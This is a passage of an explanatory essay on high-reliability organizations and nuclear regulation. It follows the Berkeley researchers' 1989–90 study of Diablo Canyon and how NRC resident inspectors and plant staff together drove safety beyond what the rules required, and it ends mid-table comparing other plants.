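# How regulators and operators produce reliability together in nuclear power and air traffic control, and what AI regulators could build

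## What the reliability researchers studied and what theories of regulation led them to expect

A high-reliability organization is one that runs a very hazardous technology at high capacity with very few serious failures. The usual examples are nuclear power plants, air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study such organizations in the mid-1980s. They and their successors wrote mostly about how these organizations work internally, including their training, their backup systems and how they pass decisions in an emergency to whoever knows most. A smaller body of work covers the regulators who oversee them. In 1989 and 1990 the Berkeley team found that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California did more for safety than its regulator required, partly because the regulator was constantly present.

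"Co-production of reliability" is a later label for that finding, and it means that the operator's own effort and outside oversight together produce safe performance. In the working paper on the case, *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, La Porte and Thomas (1993) described a "pull" from outside that matched a "push" from the plant's own operators and engineers. If the finding holds up, governments could use it as they work out how closely to watch the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

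### The Berkeley project

Karlene Roberts, who taught organizational behavior, started the project with Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marines, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist who had moved into energy and security policy. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, her history of the field, Roberts recalls that the work began in response to a growing number of disasters that seemed to have organizational causes. These included the 1981 collapse of a walkway at a Hyatt Regency hotel and the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Karl Weick, an organizational theorist, and Paul Schulman, a scholar of public administration, soon joined the group.

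The reliability researchers were answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are so complex and so tightly coupled (one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in) that serious accidents are a normal result of running them. According to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011), Perrow and La Porte, one of the reliability researchers, had both taken part in the inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which gave the two camps a common origin. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a study of aircraft carriers, opens with the prevailing view that most such organizations will sooner or later fail spectacularly. Some plainly had not, and the Berkeley group wanted to know how they avoided failure.

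The group chose its sites deliberately. According to Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, it started with the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered carriers, USS *Enterprise* and USS *Carl Vinson*. The utility's Diablo Canyon plant joined later. At a one-day workshop for the organizations aboard the *Carl Vinson*, the managers concluded that they all faced much the same problems. Three senior researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time over three years, spread out around the ship and typed up their notes every few hours. Roberts explains that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use at first because researchers need to know roughly what is going on before they can use either.

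Rochlin later drew up six criteria for a high-reliability organization. Four describe the work itself. The organization must maintain both output and safety; it cannot trade a little of one for a little of the other; it cannot learn by trial and error, because it may not get another trial after the first error; and it must manage in real time events that nobody can fully specify in advance. The other two concern outsiders. The organization must stay reliable to be allowed to keep operating, and people outside it will notice and criticize any lapse almost at once. Bourrier stresses that an organization belonged in the category because society demanded that it operate without failure, and complains that later users of the label forgot this. Outside pressure was therefore part of the definition before anyone on the team had looked closely at a regulator.

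Roberts concedes that most research in the field still picks out organizations that seem reliable and then looks for what they do. Such a study can describe how a reliable organization works, but it cannot establish that the practices it describes cause the reliability, because less reliable organizations, which were not studied, may have the same practices. Anything built on these studies shares this weakness. Perrow also complained that the researchers had grown too close to their hosts to judge them. Rochlin disliked the field's label, which seemed to promise an absolute standard of performance, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been a better word.

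Regulation was barely on the project's agenda. One of its six research questions was partly about whether hazardous systems could be designed to be easy for regulators to audit and inspect. But La Porte and Thomas say they "did not intend to address regulatory matters" at Diablo Canyon, and took the subject up only because the plant's way of dealing with its regulator was too striking to ignore.

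The subject came up at Diablo Canyon because that was where researchers could watch an operator and an outside regulator deal with each other day after day. The Navy ran the carriers. The FAA, which certifies aircraft, also runs air traffic control, so the operator and its overseer belonged to one agency, which separated the two functions internally only later. Diablo Canyon belonged to a private company and answered to a separate federal body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had an office inside the plant. La Porte and Thomas judged the plant to be more formally regulated than air traffic control.

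### Hazard and risk

The Berkeley researchers kept apart two words that ordinary speech runs together. Hazard is the harm that a failure would do. Risk, in the engineering sense that La Porte and Thomas use, is that harm multiplied by the probability that the failure will happen:

risk = probability of failure × harm if it fails

Suppose an accident at a plant would do $10 billion of damage, and good management cuts the yearly chance of it from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. The risk, or expected damage, falls from $10 million a year to $100,000 a year. The hazard, which is the damage an accident would do, is still $10 billion, and the risk will rise again if people stop paying attention. High-reliability organizations are therefore high-hazard and low-risk. Organizations that are high in both do not last long, and La Porte and Thomas call them "self-liquidating".

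A regulator also has trouble judging such a plant by its results. If the yearly chance of the accident is one in a thousand, a plant has about a 97 percent chance of getting through thirty years without it. If the yearly chance is one in a hundred thousand, that rises to above 99.9 percent. The first plant is a hundred times more dangerous than the second, but their accident records will most likely be identical. To tell them apart, an official has to look at how people do the work, which takes time on site and considerable technical knowledge.

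### What theories of regulation predicted

La Porte and Thomas searched the research on regulation for anything that resembled what they had seen at the plant. They found that most of it rested on the assumption that a firm will do whatever it can to hold down the cost of complying with rules. Such a firm can win the regulator over, resist, or do the minimum.

Scholars call it regulatory capture when a regulator is won over and drifts towards serving the interests of those it regulates. Economists such as George Stigler and political scientists such as Marver Bernstein had built theories of it. In Bernstein's version, from 1955, an agency has a life cycle in which it gradually loses its political support and expert staff, comes to rely on the industry and identify with it, and ends up protecting the firms it was meant to reform. Bernstein admitted six years later that hardly anyone had published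 the detailed studies needed to test the idea. Later writers narrowed it. They thought capture was more likely in older agencies that oversee a single industry, such as the Civil Aeronautics Board, where officials deal with the same few firms for years, depend on them for information and may hope to work for them. They expected an agency like the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces of every kind, to be much harder to capture. La Porte and Thomas found the evidence on hopes of industry jobs weak, because people do move between agencies and firms but the moves have little to do with their views on policy.

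Minimal compliance means doing only what the rules require, but it need not be grudging. A 1982 study of pollution control in Virginia found that firms obeyed the law even though violators were unlikely to be caught and would have paid little if they were. Subsidies for equipment, concern for the company's image and a general dislike of risking violations made obeying the law more attractive than breaking it.

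Inspectors in this research also described many companies that tried in good faith to comply but fell short for lack of money or knowledge, and from 1982 OSHA let companies with exemplary records take over some of its inspections. But La Porte and Thomas could not find a firm that routinely set itself stricter standards than its regulator did. The closest example was in a 1988 study by Alfred Marcus, in which some nuclear plants adopted new safety ideas before they had to, but Marcus had followed only one regulation. Another study of the period, by Jonathan Feinstein, drew on more than 1,000 inspections at 17 nuclear plants and assumed that managers want to hide violations. It scored each plant on its propensity to break the rules, so a plant that went far beyond the rules would look the same as one that just met them.

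Part of the trouble was that the evidence came mainly from case studies of pollution and workplace safety regulation, where inspectors had too many sites to watch closely. Estimates from the 1980s made each OSHA inspector responsible for roughly 1,500 to 1,700 sites. An inspector who visits a site briefly once in several years cannot easily tell whether a firm is trying to comply or stalling. Such inspectors have to guess, and then either start out strict and relax later or start with persuasion and work up to threats. They also need to be able to back up those threats. A study of dairy inspectors in Wisconsin found that poor training, and incentives to make many visits rather than good ones, left them unable to deal with farmers who would not cooperate.

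### The regulator with an office in the plant

Nuclear power was inspected far more closely. The NRC licenses the country's reactors, and it can fine a plant or shut it down. At the time of the Berkeley fieldwork, it oversaw about 110 reactors run by some 70 utilities. La Porte and Thomas counted two or three resident inspectors at each plant, who worked permanently at that one site. They had open access to its production and safety data, and up to 20 visiting specialists supported them on annual team inspections. Compared with the OSHA figures, nuclear power had somewhere between 3,000 and 5,000 times as many inspectors per site. That ratio overstates the difference, because a nuclear plant is far bigger and more complicated than the average workshop, but no plausible correction for size would close the gap.

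The arrangement was fairly new. Until the late 1970s, inspectors traveled from five regional offices. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that they spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing for inspections and evaluating them. A trial from June 1974 to October 1976 stationed inspectors at or near reactors. The NRC's staff then compared five options, ranging from keeping the regional system to putting an inspector in every control room around the clock, and recommended the middle one, a full-time inspector on site. The commissioners agreed in June 1977, and the first 20 residents started in 1978. The program therefore began before the Three Mile Island accident, which sped it up. Every operating plant site had residents by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line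 Nuclear Defenders*.

According to the NRC, the inspectors' daily work is to visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, check whether the plant has fixed the problems it has recorded, and ask employees whether anything worries them. They usually live nearby. The agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, and they must tell their managers about anyone they already know at the plant.

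Those rules are meant to prevent the capture of individual inspectors. Congress worried almost at once that an inspector who sees the same people every day would lose the ability to judge them, and the NRC responded mainly by limiting how long any inspector could stay. It has never settled on how long that limit should be. The NRC's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) covers the history up to the late 1990s, and its *Staff Requirements* (2025) gives the current limit.

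| Date | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Auditors' warning that forced moves would drive out experienced people |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| From fiscal 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | Savings on relocation costs |
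| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty in filling posts |

The five-year limit was in force while the Berkeley team was at Diablo Canyon. Every time the NRC has lengthened the stay, its reason has been staffing or money. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) voted for the latest extension, arguing that making inspectors move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. It is difficult to say whether a longer stay does any harm. In 1997 the NRC's staff thought that the five-year rule had helped to keep inspectors objective, but their figures covered only experience and turnover. Those figures point to the opposite danger, that many inspectors were still learning their plants. Congress's auditors had estimated that an inspector needs one to two years to get to know a plant, and in November 1997 the average resident inspector had been at the current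 site for 1.4 years.

Theories of regulatory capture supported conflicting predictions about nuclear plants. The NRC was an independent commission that regulated one industry and had long, close dealings with a small number of plants, which are classic conditions for capture. But it was also a young agency concerned with safety rather than prices, and many of its officials cared about protecting the public, which made capture less likely. From this literature, La Porte and Thomas concluded that one should expect the utility probably not to have captured the agency, though resident inspectors might have come to rely on plant officials for information and respect. The inspectors would know the plant well enough to tell honest effort from evasion, and would enforce the rules fairly consistently. The plant would comply whenever the threatened penalty cost more than compliance, but would have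 no reason to do more than the rules required.

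## Diablo Canyon, 1989 to 1990: a plant that did more than its regulator asked

Diablo Canyon is on an empty stretch of the California coast about 200 miles south of San Francisco. Its two reactors each generate about 1,100 megawatts, and in 1989 each earned its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), about $2.4 million a day at full power. The plant had been controversial for a decade before it opened, but after five years of operation both the industry and the NRC regarded it as one of the most productive and best-run nuclear plants in the country. By July 1989 one of its reactors had run continuously for 308 days, which the NRC noted as a national record for that design.

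The plant did not behave as theories of regulation predicted. It had made its regulator's rules part of a wider effort of its own, a continual search for errors and better procedures that La Porte and Thomas call quality enhancement. They presented the case at a conference in August 1990, revised it as the 1993 working paper and published it in a journal in 1995. In the journal article's abstract, they repeat this claim from the working paper almost word for word.

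### The fieldwork

The team arrived in early fall 1989 and spent more than 100 person-days at the plant over the next six months, at all hours. It continued collecting material until June 1990. Researchers usually came in groups of two or three and stayed for two to four days. The senior ones took the plant's training and tests, which allowed them to walk around its secure areas without an escort. The team interviewed more than 100 people, including about 30 who worked wholly or mainly in quality and safety review. It also sat in on control room shift changes, managers' weekly meetings and investigations of possible rule violations.

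Karlene Roberts gave a written survey on the plant's culture and safety to about 550 of its 1,100 employees, and about 80 percent returned it. The working paper doesn't use the results. It bases its account of regulation on what people told the researchers and what the researchers saw.

They saw the plant under pressure. Their first visit coincided with an emergency drill for some 600 people, and they later watched two refuelings, when a reactor earns nothing and hundreds of contractors come on site. PG&E wanted to cut the first refueling from about 90 days to about 70. It succeeded, and finished the second in 58. A new agreement with the state's utility commission also let the company keep what it earned from running the reactors above 58 percent of their capacity, so it had strong commercial reasons to hurry. In a *Letter Agreement* with its electrical workers' union, PG&E later proposed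 extra paid time off to encourage short and safe refuelings in 1991.

The managers had agreed to let the researchers in and had suggested starting with the drill. A badly run plant would have been less likely to agree. The team studied no other nuclear plant. It did study one of PG&E's fossil-fuel stations, which had far fewer quality and safety units, but that comparison cannot show whether Diablo Canyon was unusual among nuclear plants. La Porte and Thomas refuse to generalize to the rest of the industry. A single case is enough to refute the idea that firms never go beyond the rules, but not to show how many do.

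### Quality and safety units inside the plant

About 125 of the plant's 1,100 people worked in quality and safety units, at an estimated $100,000 per position. Another 22 did this work at the company's head office in San Francisco. The units were small, connected groups spread through operations, maintenance and engineering, and La Porte and Thomas compared them to a lymphatic network. They describe five of the units in some detail.

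| Unit at the plant | Main work | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation Protection | Sets limits on workers' exposure and stops unsafe jobs | Assistant plant manager for operations |
| Quality Control | Inspects critical repairs | Plant manager |
| On-site Safety Review Group | Reviews any activity or document it thinks bears on safety | Nuclear safety and regulatory affairs offices, San Francisco |
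| Regulatory Compliance | Runs the reviews and reports that the NRC requires | The same offices |
| Quality Assurance | Audits the other units and the procedures themselves | Senior vice president for nuclear power |

Counting the review units in San Francisco, at least four levels of management received reports about safety. A plant manager could have kept a problem quiet only if nobody with a different boss came across it. Units gained standing with senior managers by finding lapses in the work of units with lower formal status. They also had a milder incentive to help the people they inspected, since doing so improved relations with them. La Porte and Thomas found that some units competed to be first to discover a significant error or a weakness in a basic procedure. Each unit tended to think itself slightly more competent than the others.

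When someone found an equipment problem or a breach of procedure, the plant could convene a technical review group, a temporary panel of people from the departments concerned. It convened about 130 a year. The panel looked for the root cause and proposed a remedy. A committee of senior staff then reviewed the formal reports of violations, and the plant sent about a third of them to the NRC as official event reports. The researchers found no rule for when to stop analyzing. Engineers could usually get money for a better technique.

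Much of this analysis ended up as written procedure. The plant and its head office had more than 4,500 procedures, and the number was growing by about 10 percent a year. One senior engineer thought they were about 80 percent of the way to having a procedure for everything. La Porte and Thomas wondered whether so many rules might make the plant brittle and open to unpleasant surprises. But people at the plant assumed that every procedure had a flaw somewhere. One of them told the researchers, "If it seems right, we get nervous." La Porte and Thomas were partly reassured by this distrust.

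Paul Schulman, who studied maintenance and refueling for the team, emphasized this distrust more. In his 1993 article on the plant, he argued that managers with little margin for error are tempted, mistakenly, to lock performance in place with detailed rules, fixed lines of authority and sharply defined jobs. He thought reliability comes from managing changes in working relationships and practices, which also preserves some of the spare capacity, or slack, that an organization needs when something unexpected happens. His account is hard to reconcile with the engineer who wanted a procedure for everything. It fits better with another observation by La Porte and Thomas, that many of the staff had worked together for years and had adjusted to one another's skills and habits. On that reading, the plant was reliable partly because people kept arguing about the procedures and rewriting them.

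The NRC required some of the 125 positions, so the total does not measure how far the plant went beyond the rules. Every plant had to have a regulatory compliance group, and the On-site Safety Review Group met a requirement dating from the Three Mile Island accident. La Porte and Thomas say that much of what they found went well beyond the NRC's demands, but they do not separate required from voluntary work unit by unit.

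An episode from March 1990 is clearer evidence. The NRC had just approved PG&E's plan to remove a tank of boron solution from one reactor's emergency system. According to the resident inspectors' report for the NRC (1990), the company's own engineers and quality auditors then questioned the design, because conditions after an accident would be slightly harsher without the tank and some equipment might not withstand them. In response, PG&E postponed the work and began trying to get the approval reversed.

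### How the resident inspectors influenced managers

Two inspectors and two clerks worked in the NRC's office, in a corner of the main administration building near the rooms where managers met to discuss incidents. La Porte and Thomas describe the atmosphere as earnest and watchful, with a mild social discomfort that never quite went away. The NRC's inspection reports from the start (NRC, 1989) and end (NRC, 1990) of the fieldwork name the same two inspectors, senior resident P. P. Narbut and K. E. Johnston.

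At busy times about 2,000 people worked on the site, counting construction staff and contractors. "It's 2 against 2000," one of the NRC's staff told the researchers. The inspectors could not find every violation themselves, so the senior resident insisted that the plant's managers find their own problems and report them to the NRC before an inspector found them.

Penalties gave managers a reason to go along with this. When the plant found and reported a problem, managers had to show that they had analyzed it and had a solution. A serious problem might have to be solved within 72 hours or the NRC would shut the plant down. The NRC then reviewed the solution and might impose a fine. If inspectors found the problem themselves, the penalty could be much heavier, because the NRC took the discovery as a sign that self-reporting had failed.

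La Porte and Thomas illustrate this with an engineering drawing. Seven years after the plant filed it, someone found a small error in an appendix. The NRC fined the plant heavily and made it check every engineering drawing against the installed equipment, which was a great deal of work and embarrassed the engineers. The penalty makes sense because engineers and repair crews rely on the drawings to plan work and respond to emergencies, and an error that had gone unnoticed for seven years cast doubt on all the other drawings.

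Nobody at the plant seems to have been hiding the error. A regulator that punishes only concealment gives managers a reason not to look too hard, since they cannot conceal what they do not know. At Diablo Canyon the NRC also punished the plant for failing to notice the error, which gave managers a reason to search for problems as well as disclose them. Rivalry between units strengthened both incentives, because a manager who kept quiet about a problem had to worry about colleagues who would gain by finding it, as well as the two resident inspectors and the visiting inspection teams.

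Radiation protection staff could halt work on the spot during a refueling, when delay was most expensive. A senior manager in the unit told the researchers that inspectors tended to arrive expecting a cover-up, so he routinely gave them a written list of the plant's four or five most serious problems and asked them to check whether it was right and whether the solutions were working. "We try to be better than they are at finding and fixing problems," he said.

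This is one manager's account of his own conduct, and a less honest manager could use such a list to steer inspectors away from whatever it left out. That would have been risky, because problems that inspectors found themselves carried a heavier penalty. The residents also looked beyond what managers showed them. In February 1990 they watched people leave the area where the plant controlled radiation exposure, and found a single overloaded technician at the exit. About half the people leaving were setting off the alarms, mostly because of natural radon on their clothes, and some were deciding for themselves what their alarms meant. Anyone who was contaminated could have spread contamination to others in the line. The radiation protection manager agreed that technicians needed to check every alarm.

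Residents could also influence managers through delay. They could refuse to let a reactor restart, hold up a critical repair or design change, or force the plant to cut power if they found an error that nobody had reported. Each lost hour cost about $100,000, and managers also worried about losing the resident's confidence. A resident therefore seldom had to give an order. If he said he would "hope for" a change, or would feel more comfortable with one, managers thought hard before refusing, even if they saw no technical need for it. La Porte and Thomas sum up the managers' attitude as "Better be compliant than right", as long as complying was expensive but not dangerous. Managers rarely resisted, and did so when they thought the NRC's change would make the plant less safe or their own would make it safer. They almost never objected because of cost.

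A story went around the industry that any plant manager whom a resident inspector disliked would be gone within a year. La Porte and Thomas doubted that it was entirely true, but thought people acted on it anyway. They also warned against making too much of the threat, because residents seldom used their power to punish and the engineers' professional pride seemed to matter more from day to day. Staff respected inspectors according to how much the inspectors knew. When the researchers asked about the NRC, staff grumbled, then conceded that "we do things that we might not if they weren't here." That remark is the study's most direct evidence that the regulator's presence changed what the plant did. It is still the opinion of the people involved, because nobody could observe the same plant without its residents.

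### The same methods in the NRC's files

The NRC's correspondence with PG&E can be used to check parts of this account. In October 1989, soon after the researchers arrived, a resident inspector went to look at a sump, a pit at the bottom of one of the reactor buildings. If a large pipe broke, emergency pumps would draw water from this pit to keep cooling the reactor. Inside the screens around the pit, which are supposed to keep out anything that could block the pumps, the inspector found debris that had been there since at least May. A plant engineer had meant to inspect the pit that week but was waiting for workers to clean up contamination from a leaking valve, and it was the inspector who asked them to hurry.

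The NRC fined PG&E $50,000 in February 1990 for this and two related faults. The screens had gaps that staff had missed when they fixed others in 1985, and on four occasions staff had left a hatch in the screens open for 10 to 12 hours while a reactor was running. Shiffer (1990), the senior vice president for nuclear power, enclosed a check for the full amount with his *Reply to Notice of Violation*. He disputed that the open hatch had put the pit out of action, and calculated that any added risk was very low. He still promised that managers would review any future plan to open the hatch while a reactor was running, and would seek the resident inspector's agreement if they approved it. The company complied even though it thought it was right, much as La Porte and Thomas describe. The promise also gave the resident inspector a say in a decision that the plant's staff had previously made alone.

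The residents' report for early 1990 contains a milder example. Operators had noticed that certain cooling valves could close and then fail to reopen because of how they had shut down equipment for a refueling, and they had prepared temporary wiring in case this happened. A resident praised them for spotting the problem and suggested to an assistant plant manager that the written procedure include the wiring. The manager agreed to change the procedure for future refuelings.

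There is less evidence for the unequal penalties. In June 1989, Troskoski and Lieberman (1989), in *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action*, told the NRC's commissioners about $75,000 in fines that the agency was about to propose for Diablo Canyon. One set of violations concerned engineering and design, and had left the plant with fewer working backup feedwater pumps than it needed. The NRC halved that fine because of the steps the company had taken to correct the problems. The second set concerned known problems that the company had failed to correct, and its poor past performance canceled out any reduction in that fine. The NRC was adjusting fines to the company's conduct, but neither adjustment depended on who had found the problem. Shiffer's letter does not explain how the NRC arrived at $50,000 for the pit. The claim that discovery by an inspector made a penalty heavier therefore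 rests on the interviews and on the case of the drawing, for which La Porte and Thomas give neither a date nor an amount.

### The 1989 inspection of the plant's self-assessment

A few months before the Berkeley team arrived, the NRC had sent Roberts and Yost, two engineers from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, to judge how well the plant found and fixed its own problems. (This is a different Roberts from the one at Berkeley.) The engineers spent four weeks there in March and April 1989, concentrating on electrical equipment and instruments. They concluded in *Inspection of Self-Assessment Programs* (1989) that the plant's self-assessment program was "marginally satisfactory".

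Roberts and Yost found that the plant had the right procedures and enough qualified people in its review units. The problems were in the technical review groups, the panels whose number and energy later impressed the Berkeley researchers. The On-site Safety Review Group had judged about a quarter of the panels' root cause analyses in the second half of 1988 to be inadequate. Roberts and Yost checked 26 of that year's 158 reports on equipment or work that failed to meet requirements, and found six that either contained a poor analysis or resulted from an earlier poor analysis. At the two panel meetings they attended, nobody had filled in the required worksheet on root causes, and one chairman did not know about the requirement.

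Correction was also slow. The plant wanted to keep the average age of open reports below 120 days, but in early March 1989, 58 percent of the 1988 reports were still open. The plant's own reviewers had pointed out both problems in 1987. By 1989 the On-site Safety Review Group was spending about a quarter of its effort checking the panels' work, which left it less time to look for new problems.

Diablo Canyon has sensors that shut down a reactor in an earthquake. In June 1987 someone at the plant recommended more alarms on the sensors' relays, because only three of the seven had any. Managers gave the idea a low priority. In March 1988 technicians were testing one channel when a relay that had failed unnoticed in another caused the reactor to shut down. As a stopgap, managers told technicians to look for failed sensors before each test, but the same kind of shutdown happened again in September.

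The plant was better at finding problems than at fixing them. The same weakness appears throughout the rest of the NRC's record. Half of the complaint behind the July 1989 fines was that PG&E had not corrected problems it knew about. In the pit, staff had fixed some gaps in 1985 and missed the rest.

A more troubling case began in September 1989, just as the fieldwork was starting, when a construction crew digging a trench for power and telephone lines hit a buried safety-related cooling pipe and gouged it. The crew recorded the damage in the paperwork for the trench, which had nothing to do with safety, so neither managers nor operators heard about it, even though the plant's many overlapping units were supposed to keep bad news moving upward. A resident inspector came across the damage months later. The NRC had cited the plant in 1988 for breaking the same reporting procedure. The inspector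 raised the matter with managers on March 1, 1990, and they took another three weeks to tell the security department that the pipe had been exposed.

La Porte and Thomas mention neither the self-assessment inspection nor the trench. They studied how hard people searched for errors and how they felt about it, not the quality of the resulting analyses or the speed of repairs. Their description and the inspectors' can both be accurate. Inspectors write mainly about faults, and without similar files from other plants it is impossible to say whether Diablo Canyon's record was better or worse than usual. The plant did more than its regulator required when looking for problems, but in 1989 it was falling short of what the NRC wanted in correcting them.

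By the spring of 1989 the NRC had been criticizing the plant's root cause analyses for two years. PG&E had responded by making panel chairmen take training, hiring an outside expert and starting work on a new procedure. Some of the enthusiasm for root causes that the Berkeley team saw that fall may have come from this pressure. If so, the regulator had also helped to produce the habit that the researchers later described as the plant's own.

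### Whether it lasted

La Porte and Thomas were unsure how long the pattern they saw could last, because budgets were tightening and the people who had learned their work in the industry's early years would soon retire. They asked whether the next generation would remember why so much watchfulness was necessary. By the time of the 1993 paper, the NRC had only one resident inspector at the plant, and people there took this as a compliment to its safety record.

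A consulting firm surveyed the plant's safety culture in 1998, and PG&E presented the results at a public meeting with the NRC (Smith 2000, *Summary of Public Meeting Held on May 19, 2000*). The firm rated the culture "adequate to good", just above the industry's median. Of those who answered, 96 percent said they would report a possible nuclear safety problem, and 89 percent said they would take it further up the management chain if the first response did not satisfy them. Trust in management was among the things that needed to improve. The plant's zeal had surprised the Berkeley researchers, but they had used different measures, so the survey cannot show that the plant had declined. The rest of the industry may also have caught up.

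## Why a company would exceed the rules: the explanations, tested on a second Pacific Gas and Electric case

La Porte and Thomas could not fit Diablo Canyon into any theory they had read, so they made their own classification, based on how strongly the regulator can compel compliance and what the operator thinks of the regulator's idea of safe operation. An operator may think the rules are too severe, or that it can do better than they require.

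| | Regulator's means are weak | Regulator's means are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator finds the rules too severe | Evasion, or winning the regulator over | Resistance |
| Operator thinks it can do better | Regulatory responsiveness | Quality enhancement |

For La Porte and Thomas, a regulator's strength includes its power to punish, the number of inspectors at each site and how often they visit, the officials' own commitment to safety, and the agency's political support. A regulator is weaker if its officials depend on the industry for information, professional standing or their next job.

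An operator that dislikes the rules and faces a weak regulator will try to evade the rules or make the regulator more lenient. If the regulator grows stronger, the same operator will resist it. Most research on regulation describes these two responses. Regulatory responsiveness means carrying out the rules faithfully even though the regulator could do little about a breach. It requires an operator that largely accepts the regulator's idea of safety and has the means to put it into practice.

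Quality enhancement arises when a strong regulator oversees an operator that trusts its own judgment more than the regulator's. The operator cannot ignore the rules, so it builds them into a stricter system of its own. It also hires more experts, partly to run the plant safely and partly to resist regulatory demands that its engineers think would make it less safe.

La Porte and Thomas had observed only one of the responses in their table, quality enhancement. They took the others from the literature or reasoned them out, so the table is an untested classification. It also omits minimal compliance, which is roughly what they had expected to find at the plant. They suggest that the best balance lies in the middle of the table, because more effort by either side beyond that point adds needless cost. By that reasoning Diablo Canyon, in the far corner, may have been doing more than was worthwhile,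 but they offer no way to measure this.

They also name three conditions that kept the pattern going. First, everyone agreed that the technology was both valuable and dangerous, and wanted as much safety and as much output as possible. Second, the company prized technical excellence and put few limits on what it would spend to achieve it. Managers at every level told the story of a senior vice president who found the operators' toilets shabby and ordered the best in the industry. Third, the plant pushed itself, and the NRC and the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that set PG&E's prices, pushed it too. All three conditions held together at a single plant, so we can't tell from this case whether the pattern would have survived without one of them.

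### Whether self-interest is enough

There is a simpler explanation, which is that looking for faults paid. If the estimated $100,000 for each of the plant's 125 quality and safety positions is a yearly figure, then:

125 positions × $100,000 = $12.5 million a year

$12.5 million ÷ $2.4 million a day = 5.2 days

One reactor at full power earned enough in a little over five days to cover the units' cost for the year. At 90 percent of capacity, the plant's average over two years, its two reactors would bring in nearly $1.6 billion a year, and the units cost less than 1 percent of that. The researchers recorded three unplanned reactor trips during their six months on site, and a reactor often needed several days to return to full power after one. The units would cover their cost if they prevented two three-day shutdowns a year.

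The state's rate agreement gave PG&E more to gain or lose from how much the reactors ran. California had traditionally let utilities earn a profit of about 10 percent on their investments. Under the new agreement, PG&E could recover very little of its past spending on the plant from customers if the reactors ran below 58 percent of capacity, then the industry's average. Above that level, it could recover an agreed amount and keep the extra revenue. At 90 percent, the output above the threshold was worth about $560 million a year.

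A company that cared only about money would therefore have had good reason to employ these people. La Porte and Thomas concede that the plant may have been spending heavily to avoid violations that would have cost more. But the rate agreement cannot have started the habit, because it was new when the researchers arrived in 1989, and the plant's own reviewers had been criticizing its analyses of faults since at least 1987.

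Self-interest is also hard to separate from regulation, because the NRC helped determine what was in the owner's interest. Debris in a pit that feeds emergency pumps does not reduce a reactor's output, so on its own it costs the owner nothing unless a large pipe breaks. But the NRC had the power to shut the reactor down, so the debris could lose the owner money immediately.

Without that power, an owner has less reason to prevent an accident than the public does. *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft report for the NRC by Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992), explains why. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, and a serious accident could easily cost more than that. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, caps what the industry has to pay. Customers have no choice of supplier, so they cannot punish a careless utility by switching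 to a safer one.

Money explains only part of this behavior. It gives a manager a reason to employ people who look for faults, but it doesn't give engineers a reason to distrust a procedure that seems right, or one unit a reason to try to find an error before another does. It could also have encouraged silence, because a radiation technician who halted a refueling caused a definite financial loss to prevent a harm that might never have happened. Staff who stop work under those conditions need some motive besides revenue, or at least confidence that their bosses will not hold it against them.

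But that motive may have grown out of enforcement. La Porte and Thomas cite an earlier study by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who found that large firms facing tough penalties hire specialists to keep them out of trouble. Over time the specialists gain authority and change how other managers think, sometimes by warning of tougher enforcement to get money for equipment. This process had gone further at Diablo Canyon, where people who thought like these specialists were running the plant. If Bardach and Kagan are right, years of fearing the regulator can produce professional pride, so both explanations could be true. The cost calculation suggests a limit on how far the case applies. Quality enhancement was cheap compared with the plant's revenue, and an operator that loses little when its system stops would need a stronger ethos or a stronger regulator to do as much.

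### Evidence from other nuclear plants

Every American nuclear plant answers to the NRC and loses money when it stops running, so those two facts alone can't explain why Diablo Canyon behaves differently from some other plants.

*Responses to Externally Induced Innovation* (Marcus, 1988) examines how nuclear plants reacted to a single rule. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required newly licensed plants to have five full-time engineers who would study mishaps at their own and other plants and report to someone outside the chain of command for producing power. The rule did not apply to older plants. Marcus and his team compared the NRC's standard text with the rules in force at 24 of the country's 72 licensed plants. In 1982 they visited 13 of the 24 and held 80 interviews with safety reviewers.

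Marcus classed five plants as rule-bound. Two were new plants that had copied the NRC's model exactly, and three were older plants that had changed little. He classed the other eight as autonomous. Four were new plants that had adapted the model to suit themselves, and four were older plants that had set up such a group, or begun to staff one, without having to.

| Average per plant | Rule-bound (5 plants) | Autonomous (8 plants) |
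|---|---|---|
| Safety events reported, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| Safety events reported, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| Safety events reported, 1983 | 98.6 | 56.0 |
| Events due to human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| Share of generating capacity used, 1982 | 59.6% | 61.7% |

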